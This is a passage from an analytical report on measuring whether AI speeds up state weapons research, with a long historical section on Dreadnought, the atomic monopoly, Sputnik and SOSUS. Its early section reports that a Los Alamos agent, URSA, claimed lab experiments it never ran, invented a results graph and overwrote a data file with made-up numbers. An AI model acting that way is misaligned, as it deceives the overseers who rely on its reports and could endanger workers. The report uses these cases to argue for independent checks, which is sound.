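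Aires Tide is only weak evidence that AI can also save time by reducing the number of cycles, because the team built several vehicles during the project. Cheap printing may even encourage engineers to build more prototypes, which can help them learn but is a different way to save time.

### Trusting the output

Extra checking would offset some of the time saved by faster design. If the ten-times-faster design in the example needed three more months of checking, the cycle would take 16.2 months and the overall speed-up would fall from 1.8 times to 1.5 times.

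URSA's failures show why checking is necessary. Grosskopf and colleagues asked it to find alloys that would perform well at very low temperatures. URSA planned to melt batches of metal, weld them and test them in extreme cold. It had no laboratory, but it then reported that it had done this work and that the results were excellent. It kept reporting physical experiments even though the researchers told it repeatedly that it could not carry them out.

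In another case, a faulty connection kept URSA from running the Helios simulation. URSA noted the problem, then produced a plausible graph of steadily improving designs and reported that it had found the best one. On a third occasion, its own code failed to read a data file, and it overwrote the file with made-up numbers in the right format, though the researchers had a backup. They warn that someone who looks only at the final results of a long automated study could easily miss such steps, and recommend keeping a log of the agent's actions that does not depend on the AI model.

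These errors came from older models, and newer ones may make fewer. But rare errors can be harder to catch because people stop looking for them. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026) suggests that the system could help modernise the stockpile, but describes better safeguards against such errors as crucial for high-stakes work.

Menon and colleagues reduced the risk by giving MADA's agents a few narrow tools instead of letting them write arbitrary code. They also required human approval before each major set of simulations, because fully autonomous versions had wasted computing time on badly planned runs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes other agents that work with human guidance and validation. These precautions are reasonable, but work pauses at each approval step until a person responds.

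Warheads are especially hard to check without nuclear tests. Engineers can test an AI-designed bracket in an oven, but for the nuclear explosion itself, reviewers have to compare a new design with old test data and other calculations. The further the design departs from those the United States once tested, the less reviewers can learn from the comparison. AI is therefore likely to save the most time on non-nuclear parts and small changes to familiar designs.

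Staff at Los Alamos mostly describe AI as another piece of scientific equipment. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses it to run a particle accelerator, told Vox that "it's just more math". Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director of weapons, rejected the idea that its scientists were building Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. They have a point, since none of the published tools has any role in launching weapons. The critics who follow the laboratories most closely worry about more ordinary mistakes.

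Earl Lawrence, one of URSA's developers, thinks the laboratories need to be deliberate about how they train young scientists, who used to learn their craft by doing the routine work that AI now does. Otherwise, the laboratories could eventually have fewer people able to tell when the AI tools are wrong.

### Who oversees faster work

Tri-Valley CAREs argues that AI could speed up weapons work while public oversight stays slow and limited. About 89 per cent of Livermore's requested budget for fiscal 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities. Outsiders usually follow that work through safety analyses, environmental documents and public meetings. If more of the reasoning happens inside classified databases and commercial software, outsiders will have less to examine.

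Tri-Valley CAREs is also concerned about safety at the laboratory. The Department of Energy wants AI to help with safety planning at hazardous weapons facilities, and Scientific American reports that the department's outline documents include the phrase "removing red tape". A model that relied on outdated records could miss a hazard and leave workers with the wrong protective equipment. The group's *Letter to the Editor, Pleasanton Weekly* adds that AI may not detect failing equipment, staff shortages or other work nearby.

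Tri-Valley CAREs warns that AI could cause such an error at Livermore but gives no example of it happening there. The warning is credible because URSA has made up experiments. A false report that a weld had passed its tests would be dangerous in a building that handles explosives or plutonium.

Laboratory leaders say people will remain responsible. Williams writes that AI can support human experts but never replace their judgement or accountability, and Livermore's director, Kim Budil, promises to use it responsibly. Tri-Valley CAREs wants those promises made specific, with rules on when staff may not use AI, written records of uncertainty, and verification by someone independent of the project. These demands seem modest for work this dangerous. Los Alamos's own researchers similarly recommend independent logs.

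Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Livermore, is more worried about where the results end up. He told Scientific American that much of the science the department wants to speed up has both civilian and military uses. He suggested spending part of the Genesis money on countermeasures and on protecting discoveries from hackers.

Independent checks would use up some of the time AI saves, and competition with other countries makes the delay harder to accept. Grosskopf and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse agents like URSA to design destructive technologies, but add that a country without such agents risks falling behind in an arms race. A laboratory that thinks this way has a reason to keep its checks short, particularly if it suspects laboratories in Russia or China are doing the same.

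## How to measure whether frontier models speed up state weapons research

AI's contribution to projects such as Aires Tide is uncertain mainly because nobody did the same work without AI. Showing that a frontier model speeds up a weapons programme requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without it, with the same staff, budget and safety standards. The time should be measured until a design passes a physical test, since a laboratory can produce ten times as many drawings without getting a weapon any sooner. Nobody has published such a comparison for a weapons laboratory.

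State weapons laboratories have an obvious reason for secrecy, since revealing which calculations AI had sped up would show their rivals where to use it. AI companies, meanwhile, have mostly tested whether their products would help people they do not want to help. A state laboratory can instead be an invited customer, as Los Alamos was when OpenAI delivered o3.

### What the developers test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets thresholds of AI capability that call for stronger safeguards. Its two weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who want to make a known weapon, and the other concerns a well-resourced team developing a new one. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities that could use the model instead of having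 to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

Another threshold is much more relevant to state weapons research. It covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress might upset the global balance of power, and Anthropic names weapons development as an example. But "for now" the company tests only for faster AI research, which it considers easier to assess and likely to lead to the other dangers. That is a sensible priority for a company with limited time, but it means the tests don't measure whether AI speeds up weapons research.

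Anthropic's policy of March 2025 also had a threshold for helping "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current list of thresholds has no equivalent. Even the old threshold was not aimed at the American, Russian or Chinese laboratories, which have far more than moderate resources.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. For biological and chemical weapons, the lower threshold assumes a novice with some relevant training, and the higher one includes an expert creating a new threat. The framework lists nuclear and radiological weapons separately, among areas that need more research.

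OpenAI's cyber threshold applies regardless of who uses the model. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. Government hackers would want these abilities, so cyberweapons are the one kind of state weapon that OpenAI's tests address fairly directly.

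The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes nuclear weapons, but it assumes a user with low to medium resources. The company has since advertised for specialists to test how much its models help with fission, fusion and "thermonuclear weapons proliferation", according to *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026). Proliferation usually means the spread of weapons to states or groups that lack them, so these tests may reveal little about how much the models would help an established nuclear power.

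None of these versions has a threshold for designing missiles, submarines or other conventional weapons.

### Why help for a novice is a poor guide

Suppose a job has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A novice who gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If a model raises the success rate for each step to 80 per cent, the novice succeeds in about 11 per cent of attempts, or 110 times as often. An expert team that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time already succeeds in 82 per cent of attempts. If the same model raises the rate for each step to 99 per cent, the team succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts, only about a tenth more often. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model could increase a novice's chance of success by a much larger factor than an expert team's.

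An agent can also help experts without helping novices. One that sets up thousands of simulations, as MADA does, is useful only to people who have a trustworthy simulation program, a supercomputer to run it on and enough experience to notice a wrong answer. A novice given the same agent would probably get nowhere, so a test on novices would make it look harmless.

Novices and laboratories also use different products. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, while the US laboratories have a model with safeguards configured for their work. A test of the public version could understate the help a laboratory gets, and a test of the newest model could overstate it if the laboratory cannot yet use that model. Generous and colleagues argued in November 2025 that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs, because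 it lacked the computing infrastructure and bought technology too slowly.

### OpenAI's figures on its own research

The closest public figures come from AI companies' studies of their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how much coding agents speed up the company's work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

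The time an agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check, as well as on how often it succeeds. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person starts from scratch if the attempt failed. At a 46 per cent success rate, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. At March's rate it would have gone only 1.07 times as fast. But if checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours, and the agent slows the work down. A weapons laboratory could benefit less from the same agent than most software companies, because it has to check the work more carefully.

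OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the increase may not be due to improved ability alone. The rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a long physics simulation for problems seems similar to monitoring a training run. The rate for warhead engineering is hard to guess because the work uses secret data that no commercial model has been trained on.

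The figures are good evidence that agents can now take over substantial pieces of technical work, and that their share of the work roughly doubled in seven months. They cannot show how much sooner OpenAI makes a discovery, let alone how much sooner a laboratory finishes a missile. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available computing power had also grown substantially.

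### The UK's hardest simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test much closer to weapons work. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

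For cyberweapons, this is strong evidence. Finding a route into a network and writing the tools to exploit it is most of what developing such a weapon involves, and the models did it alone. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply a success rate of at least about 78 per cent on this network, with 95 per cent confidence. They are much weaker evidence about other networks. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team is a serious limitation, but the missing safeguards matter little here, since a government would probably arrange to have them removed.

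Calculating a speed-up from this result would require knowing how long a government's own hackers take to do the same job with and without the model. The running times only allow a comparison between models. The median fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newer model was 2.8 times as fast even though both had perfect scores.

The result is weak evidence about missiles and warheads, which are slower to test. The Dark Eagle missile team had to wait months for another flight, whereas a simulated network responds to every attempt immediately. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run also cost $168, so a model can fail hundreds of times and keep going.

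### Four ways to measure a speed-up

Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether AI caused an improvement. Researchers give engineers harmless tasks that resemble weapons work, randomly decide who may use AI, and time them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a similar trial with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Today's models are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the mistaken belief is a good reason to time people instead of asking them how much AI helped. METR (2026) later criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its case about automated research, citing the survey's sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

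Trials have become harder to run as AI has improved, because fewer people want to work without it. When OpenAI surveyed researchers about a hypothetical trade-off, the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep coding agents. Engineers who agree to work without AI may be the ones who gain least from it, which would make a trial understate the benefit. Tasks short enough for a trial also leave out most of the work in a weapons programme.

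Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored problems, are cheaper, and researchers can run them on a new model within days. Researchers could write one from unclassified physics design problems, such as fusion capsules, shock waves in metal or the heating of a re-entry vehicle. In its advertisement, DeepMind asks for similar tests, built from "dual use science proxies" for weapons topics.

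An answer can score well on automatic tests and still be unusable. METR (2025) gave real software tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the automatic tests on 38 per cent of them, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 pieces of its work by hand, they found none fit to use as it stood. Similarly, a capsule design could score well in simulation but be impossible to manufacture. A benchmark also tests the model alone, but the important question is how much the model adds to a team that already has its own experts and software.

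Good benchmarks don't last, either. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, and models beat it on their first attempt. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. In weapons physics, benchmark designers can also publish less about a problem the closer it comes to a real weapon.

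Analysts could avoid artificial tasks by using records of the time between programme milestones. They could compare how long programmes took from requirement to first flight, or from first flight to certification, before and after adopting AI. But there are few programmes, and they vary widely. If AI cut a 12-year programme by 27 per cent and programme lengths had a standard deviation of four years, an analyst would need about 24 programmes with AI and 24 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The United States has only a handful of warhead programmes under way, and one that used today's models from the start would not finish until the mid-2030s.

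Measuring shorter intervals, such as the time from first drawing to first ground test, would give an answer sooner. But programmes might speed up without AI, because the Pentagon is waiving requirements and the laboratories are printing more parts. Officials can also move a milestone. Dark Eagle entered service before its testers had enough data to judge it, so its development looks faster or slower depending on which date an analyst chooses.

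AI could even help a great deal without any visible speedup, if it only made up for an ageing factory or a shortage of staff. Anthropic faced the same ambiguity in its own threshold for AI progress, and decided in July 2026 that steady progress would not cross it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. That choice suits a company watching for runaway progress, but a measure of what AI contributes to a weapons laboratory should also count the slowdown it prevents.

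Only classified government tests can use real weapon designs, secret data and the engineers who do the work. NNSA has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, though the publicly stated aim was to stop the models from spreading dangerous knowledge. A test of how much the models help the weapons laboratories could use the same facilities. But outsiders could not check the result, and the government would have a reason to exaggerate it because it wants rivals to believe its laboratories are fast.

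### Outside assessors in a closed laboratory

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly addresses the problem of trust. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power and staffing, reading employee surveys and interviewing about 15 people. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

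The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, but METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. Even with cooperation from a company that sells software, outsiders got a wide range and could publish only part of the reasons for it, and a weapons laboratory would redact more.

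The United States could still try a similar arrangement. GAO has auditors with security clearances and already reviews nuclear weapons programmes. It could examine classified records, publish a range for how much time AI had saved, and describe what it had left out. Congress would probably believe the result, but foreign governments might not. Fujimoto and Benz observe that arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI.

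The Anthropic assessment also illustrates that AI can speed up researchers much more than it speeds up research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI must make researchers' work perhaps ten times faster to double overall progress, partly because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of labour, so a tenfold gain in labour makes that progress 3.2 times as fast. If labour had a weight of 20 per cent instead of 50, progress would be only 1.6 times as fast. Nobody has worked out the weights for weapons research, but its dependence on slow physical experiments suggests that labour counts for less there.

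### A trial with two teams and one part

Researchers could run a useful public study without using any secrets. They could ask two teams of aerospace engineers to design a bracket that holds an instrument package inside the nose of a research rocket. The bracket would have to stay below a set weight and survive a fixed programme of shaking and heating. The researchers would match the teams for experience and toss a coin to decide which one gets a frontier model. Both teams would have the same simulation software, metal printer and budget.

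Each team would be timed from when it received the requirement until one of its printed brackets passed testing. Technicians would test the brackets without knowing which team had made them. The researchers would record the engineers' working hours, the calendar time and the number of brackets that failed. Suppose the team without AI needed 400 working hours and ten weeks, and the team with AI needed 160 hours and seven weeks. The engineers with AI would have been 2.5 times as productive but only 1.4 times as fast in delivering the part, and a rival government would care mostly about the speed of delivery. The number of failed brackets would show whether AI led to fewer rounds of building and testing or only shortened the design work in each round.

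One pair of teams would prove little, because one team might be better than the other. Researchers would need several pairs, and each pair could do a second part with the AI switched to the other team. If two equally good teams' times typically differed by a factor of about 1.6, researchers would need about 14 comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up, and about six for a doubling. A government that plans to spend billions on the Genesis Mission could afford this.

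A bracket is far simpler than a warhead, and the trial would leave out certification, factory production and coordination between sites. The result would therefore be an estimate for only one part of the development cycle, which could be used in a calculation for the whole cycle. NNSA could then repeat the trial privately with a real non-nuclear component and its own engineers to check whether the public estimate was a good guide. Adding student teams to the public trial would also test whether the amount AI helps novices predicts how much it helps experts.

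## What past surprises in weapons did to deterrence

Nobody has yet measured how much AI speeds up weapons research, so the best evidence about sudden leads comes from past ones. The table compares five. Each lead starts with the leader's first working example and ends with the rival's first comparable one. The exception is undersea listening, where the lead ends when the rival learned how well the system worked.

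| Surprise | Length of lead | Did the rival know? | What the leader gained | How the rival responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Dreadnought, a new kind of battleship (Britain, 1906) | 34 months | Yes | Kept its naval superiority | Built its own, and more each year |
| Atomic bomb (US, 1945) | 49 months | Yes | Probably some Soviet caution, few concessions | Crash programme and a show of defiance |
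| Hydrogen bomb (US, 1952) | 9 months to a smaller Soviet device, about 3 years to a similar one | Yes | Little | Continued a programme already under way |
| Long-range missile and Sputnik (Soviet Union, 1957) | 15 months for the missile, 4 for the satellite | Yes, but it exaggerated the lead | Prestige and a few years of bluffing | Built far more missiles |
| Undersea listening (US, 1954) | Well over a decade | Not how well it worked | Could track Soviet submarines | Quieter submarines, much later |

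No rival went to war to end one of these leads, and none conceded much because of one. The reasons differ, and some may not apply to weapons designed with AI.

### HMS Dreadnought

A typical battleship of 1900 carried four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones. HMS Dreadnought, which joined the Royal Navy on 2 December 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side. Its steam turbines also made it faster than older battleships. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), the ship made all other battleships obsolete, including Britain's own.

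In 1903, the Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti publicised the idea of a battleship with only big guns, and the British knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies had similar plans. In Germany, Kaiser Wilhelm II approved such a design in March 1905, more than six months before British workers laid Dreadnought's keel. Yet the first German ship of the type, Nassau, did not enter service until 1 October 1909.

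Germany finished its ship 34 months after Britain. About 22 months of that delay came from laying the keel later, and the other 12 from taking 26 months to build the ship, compared with Britain's 14. Before construction could start, German designers spent a year revising the plans, and parliament had to approve the money. The bigger ships also needed larger docks and a wider canal between the Baltic and the North Sea. Faster design might have saved part of that year, but most of Britain's lead came from its shipyards and from using guns and turrets already finished for other ships.

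*Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010) explains that the Royal Navy had usually let other navies innovate, then relied on its shipyards to build its own version of any useful improvement faster than the inventor could. Critics complained that Admiral John Fisher had thrown away Britain's large lead in older battleships by going first with the Dreadnought. Huntington expected qualitative arms races to have this levelling effect. Ross argues that a dominant power can still gain by forcing the pace of innovation, because it can steer the competition towards whatever its rivals do worst.

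Other navies copied HMS *Dreadnought*, but Fisher may not have wanted a battleship race. In *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Ross describes the ship as a technology demonstrator for the fast, lightly armoured cruisers that Fisher hoped would replace battleships.

In *England and the German Fleet* (1920), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, claimed that Britain had forced dreadnoughts on Germany and every other navy. He was defending his own record, however, and the historian Ivo Lambi notes that Tirpitz had announced as early as 1901 or 1902 that he intended to seek a new navy law. Dreadnought therefore affected the kind of ships Germany built more than its decision to build warships.

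*Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) describes what followed. In 1906 Germany planned to build three large ships a year, and in 1908 it raised the number to four. In 1909 the British, suspecting that Germany was secretly building even faster, ordered a huge programme. Britain entered the First World War with 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, against Germany's 26. It had kept its superiority but could not use it to secure an agreement, because neither side would accept terms that left it worse off.

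Losing the naval race made German leaders more afraid that their country would cease to be a world power. Bönker concludes that the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but considers this panic a necessary condition for the risks German leaders took that July. If so, the most dangerous reaction to the naval race came years after the surprise, when Germany had already lost.

### Why the atomic monopoly brought few concessions

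The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested its own on 29 August 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes that American policy between the two tests depended heavily on guesses about how long the monopoly would last. Even the monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from cutting the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin on 24 June 1948, 14 months before it had a bomb.

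The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the political scientist Paul Avey counts nine American atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. He reports that only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them until mid-1948, and that a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. All the crews together could make two ready each day, so preparing 50 would have taken 25 days. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the country had no assembled bombs as late as 1947. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack in late 1948, half the simulated bombs fell more than 10,100 feet from the target, too far for a bomb like Hiroshima's to destroy it.

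The Soviet Union could also do great harm without atomic weapons. It had about 175 divisions, and American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in six months or less. They expected to answer with a slow atomic bombing campaign, which would not win the war by itself, so the United States would still have had to raise an army and retake Europe.

Stalin also resisted because he feared that giving way once would invite more demands, so he and his foreign minister, Molotov, tried to seem unimpressed. Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with "weak nerves". The Americans did not press hard. Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime, and although the United States sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain during the Berlin crisis, none of them could carry an atomic bomb. Avey thinks Soviet leaders probably knew that.

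Designing bombs faster would have helped the United States little in 1946, when it was short of bombs, crews and suitable aircraft. A software weapon would not face those shortages, but a government that used one to make threats would find, as the United States did, that the governments it threatened refused to look weak.

### The view that the monopoly restrained Stalin

Avey nevertheless argues that the bomb shaped Soviet behaviour. In August 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan, but dropped the request when Truman refused. In 1946 he withdrew his troops from Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for control of its straits. He also held back during the Berlin blockade. Soviet officers kept working with Western officers at the city's air safety centre, which helped the Western airlift. They did not jam its radars, and they allowed some trade in food and coal. Stalin gave up the blockade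 after almost 11 months.

In private, Soviet leaders took the bomb very seriously. Stalin told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us", and he spent heavily on the project although the economy was in ruins. Six days after the Berlin blockade began, the Soviet leadership approved new anti-aircraft forces, mainly to protect Moscow.

These facts are good evidence that Stalin feared atomic attack, but weaker evidence that this fear determined what he did in Berlin. Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when they planned the blockade. The Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people, so it had other reasons to avoid a war, especially with an opponent whose economy was several times larger.

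The historian David Holloway thinks the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force but also less willing to compromise, and Avey agrees. This makes sense because a government can quietly drop a plan to seize territory and deny it ever had one, but everyone notices if it hands territory over. A large lead is therefore more useful for preventing a rival from making a move than for getting it to reverse one it has already made.

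Holloway's conclusion also explains why a lead can look useless to the state that has it. Americans could see the blockade but not what Stalin would have tried if they had not had the bomb. After the 1949 test, Stalin remarked that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or 18 months later, the Americans might have used theirs on his country. Some Americans argued for attacking first, but Truman never did.

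### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The first American test, on 1 November 1952, released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what the whole American stockpile of 1949 could have released. But the device was the size of a small building, too large for any aircraft to drop.

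On 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a fusion device about a twenty-sixth as powerful as the American one but, as *The Soviet Response* points out, small enough for an aircraft to carry. The United States tested a deliverable hydrogen bomb on 1 March 1954, and the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb on 22 November 1955. The Americans therefore led by about three years in explosive design and by less than two in usable high-yield bombs. For a few months before the American test in March 1954, the Soviet Union arguably had the better weapon.

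The Soviet test came soon after the American one because, as with the dreadnoughts, the rival had started work before the surprise. Truman had announced in January 1950 that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb, and in December 1951 the Soviet government ordered its scientists to test their device by March 1953, a deadline they missed. A rival could not start early if AI produced a weapon that nobody else had thought of.

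It is hard to name anything the United States gained from building the hydrogen bomb first, perhaps because the Soviet Union already had atomic bombs. In the long run the hydrogen bomb may have strengthened deterrence, since a state needs fewer surviving bombs to retaliate if each can destroy a large city. But in the short run it made striking first more tempting, because both sides kept their bombs at airfields that the other could destroy.

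Later developers of the hydrogen bomb varied widely in speed. China tested one in June 1967, only 32 months after its first atomic test, according to *The 'Nuclear Club' expands*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes the three tests in 1966 and 1967 that led to it. The same step had taken the United States more than seven years and the Soviet Union more than six. But France, which also knew that such a bomb was possible, took eight and a half years. China's 32 months also don't measure the American lead over China, which was more than 14 years.

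### Sputnik and the "missile gap"

In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) explains that American leaders had received years of warnings, while the public had not. The United States launched a satellite less than four months later and flew an ICBM over its full range in November 1958.

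The Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) reported around 1960 was imaginary. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a declassified recollection from inside US intelligence, describes press reports that the Soviet Union had hundreds of ICBM launchers ready for use and the United States had none. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Even the intelligence agencies disagreed, with estimates for mid-1961 ranging from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a declassified paper from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

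The United States began photographing Soviet territory from Corona spy satellites in August 1960. On 21 September 1961, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). According to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, President Kennedy then learned that the missile gap was a myth, almost four years after Sputnik.

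The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the exaggeration and used it to bluff. This helped to provoke a large American missile programme, which continued after the photographs showed that the Soviet lead hardly existed. The Soviet Union was now far behind, and many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to catch up. The supposed lead thus contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. The Soviet Union also expanded its ICBM force at home. The Office of the Historian records an American estimate of 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964, at least eight times the number in the 1961 estimate.

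Satellites could settle the argument over the missile gap because an ICBM launch site is large and hard to hide, but they can't show whose laboratories design weapons faster. If American officials wrongly came to believe that China was ahead in weapons design, or Chinese officials that the United States was, they might have no equivalent of the Corona photographs to correct them, and the mistake could last longer than the four years that belief in the missile gap did.

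### Undersea listening and a hidden aircraft

The longest lead in the table came from the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of underwater microphones connected by cable to stations on shore, which the US Navy developed in the early 1950s. It relied on the discovery that low-frequency sound, including the noise of submarines, can travel hundreds of miles through the sea. Howard (2011), in *Fixed Sonar Systems*, calls it one of the most successful ways of detecting and tracking submarines. SlashGear's *How Underwater Microphones Helped The US Detect Russian Subs Entering The Atlantic* dates the first station to 18 September 1954.

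The Soviet Union learned how well SOSUS worked only with the help of an American spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, according to DOSITS's *The Cold War*. SlashGear dates the leaks to the 1970s and 1980s. The US government did not admit the system existed until 1991, Marine Technology News reports.

SOSUS would have helped the United States sink Soviet submarines in a war. Because the Soviet Union did not know what SOSUS could do, the system neither deterred it nor caused panic. Soviet commanders probably thought their submarines were safer than they were, and discovering the truth during a crisis could have been very dangerous. The Soviet Union later built quieter submarines and gave some of them longer-range missiles, which they could fire from waters closer to home. It also had land-based missiles throughout, so SOSUS alone never threatened its whole deterrent.

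The system resembles software that would find submarines in data from existing sensors, the AI weapon that most worries people who expect a decisive advantage. The software would be harder to discover than the system because it would need no new cables or shore stations.

States can hide large objects too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) reports that the United States flew the F-117, an aircraft shaped to evade radar, within 31 months of deciding to build it. The aircraft first flew in June 1981, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988. This weakens the argument that production gives rivals warning. A few dozen aircraft are much easier to hide than thousands of missile interceptors, but a few dozen of the right weapon might be enough to undermine deterrence.

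### How far the cases can be trusted

Five cases without an attack are too few to settle the argument either way, and they leave room for a serious risk. Even if every surprise had a 45 per cent chance of provoking an attack, there would be a 5 per cent chance of getting through five without one. The risk also grows with the number of surprises. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of provoking an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 23 per cent over five surprises and 64 per cent over 20. AI could therefore make war more likely by producing surprises more often, even if none was worse than Sputnik.

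Famous cases probably exaggerate how much a typical surprise upsets rivals, because people remember Dreadnought and Sputnik for the alarm they caused and forget the many new weapons that caused none. Famous cases also leave out slower changes, such as the multiple-warhead missiles that both superpowers deployed in the 1970s, which did a lot of harm to deterrence without surprising anyone.

Two other omissions make the record look too reassuring. Some weapons programs presumably remain secret, so leads may have lasted longer than the record shows. Historians can also study only the surprises that did not end in a nuclear war, since such a war might have left no one to record it.

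The biggest difference from the past is that no earlier leading state could speed up many kinds of weapon at once. Its rivals could therefore concentrate on one response, as Stalin could by putting his best scientists on the bomb and Tirpitz could by focusing on large ships. Suppose a state can run two crash programmes at a time and each takes four years. It can answer one surprise in four years, but it would need 12 to answer six that arrive together. In this respect, the historical cases understate the danger. But the leading state would also have to build six new weapons, and unless AI helps its factories as much as its designers, it may finish them no faster than its rival finishes the answers.

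The older cases look too alarming today because neither Germany in 1906 nor the Soviet Union in 1948 could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If four years of atomic monopoly won the United States few concessions from the Soviet Union, a lead in conventional weapons should win even fewer from Russia or China now, as long as it leaves their retaliatory forces intact.

The outcomes of these cases also depended on who was ahead. Truman told his defence secretary he prayed he would never have to use the bomb again. A leader who wanted to use it, or who believed the chance would soon be gone, might have gained more from the nuclear monopoly or started a war by trying.

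## Whether AI speeds imitation and espionage as much as invention

How long a military lead lasts depends on the rival's speed as much as the leader's. Germany had its own dreadnought within three years of Britain, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. Scholars disagree about whether diffusion, the spread of a military technology from its first developer to other states, has become faster or slower since then. AI complicates the question because a state can use it to copy weapons as well as to invent them.

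### Why stealth fighters are harder to copy than battleships

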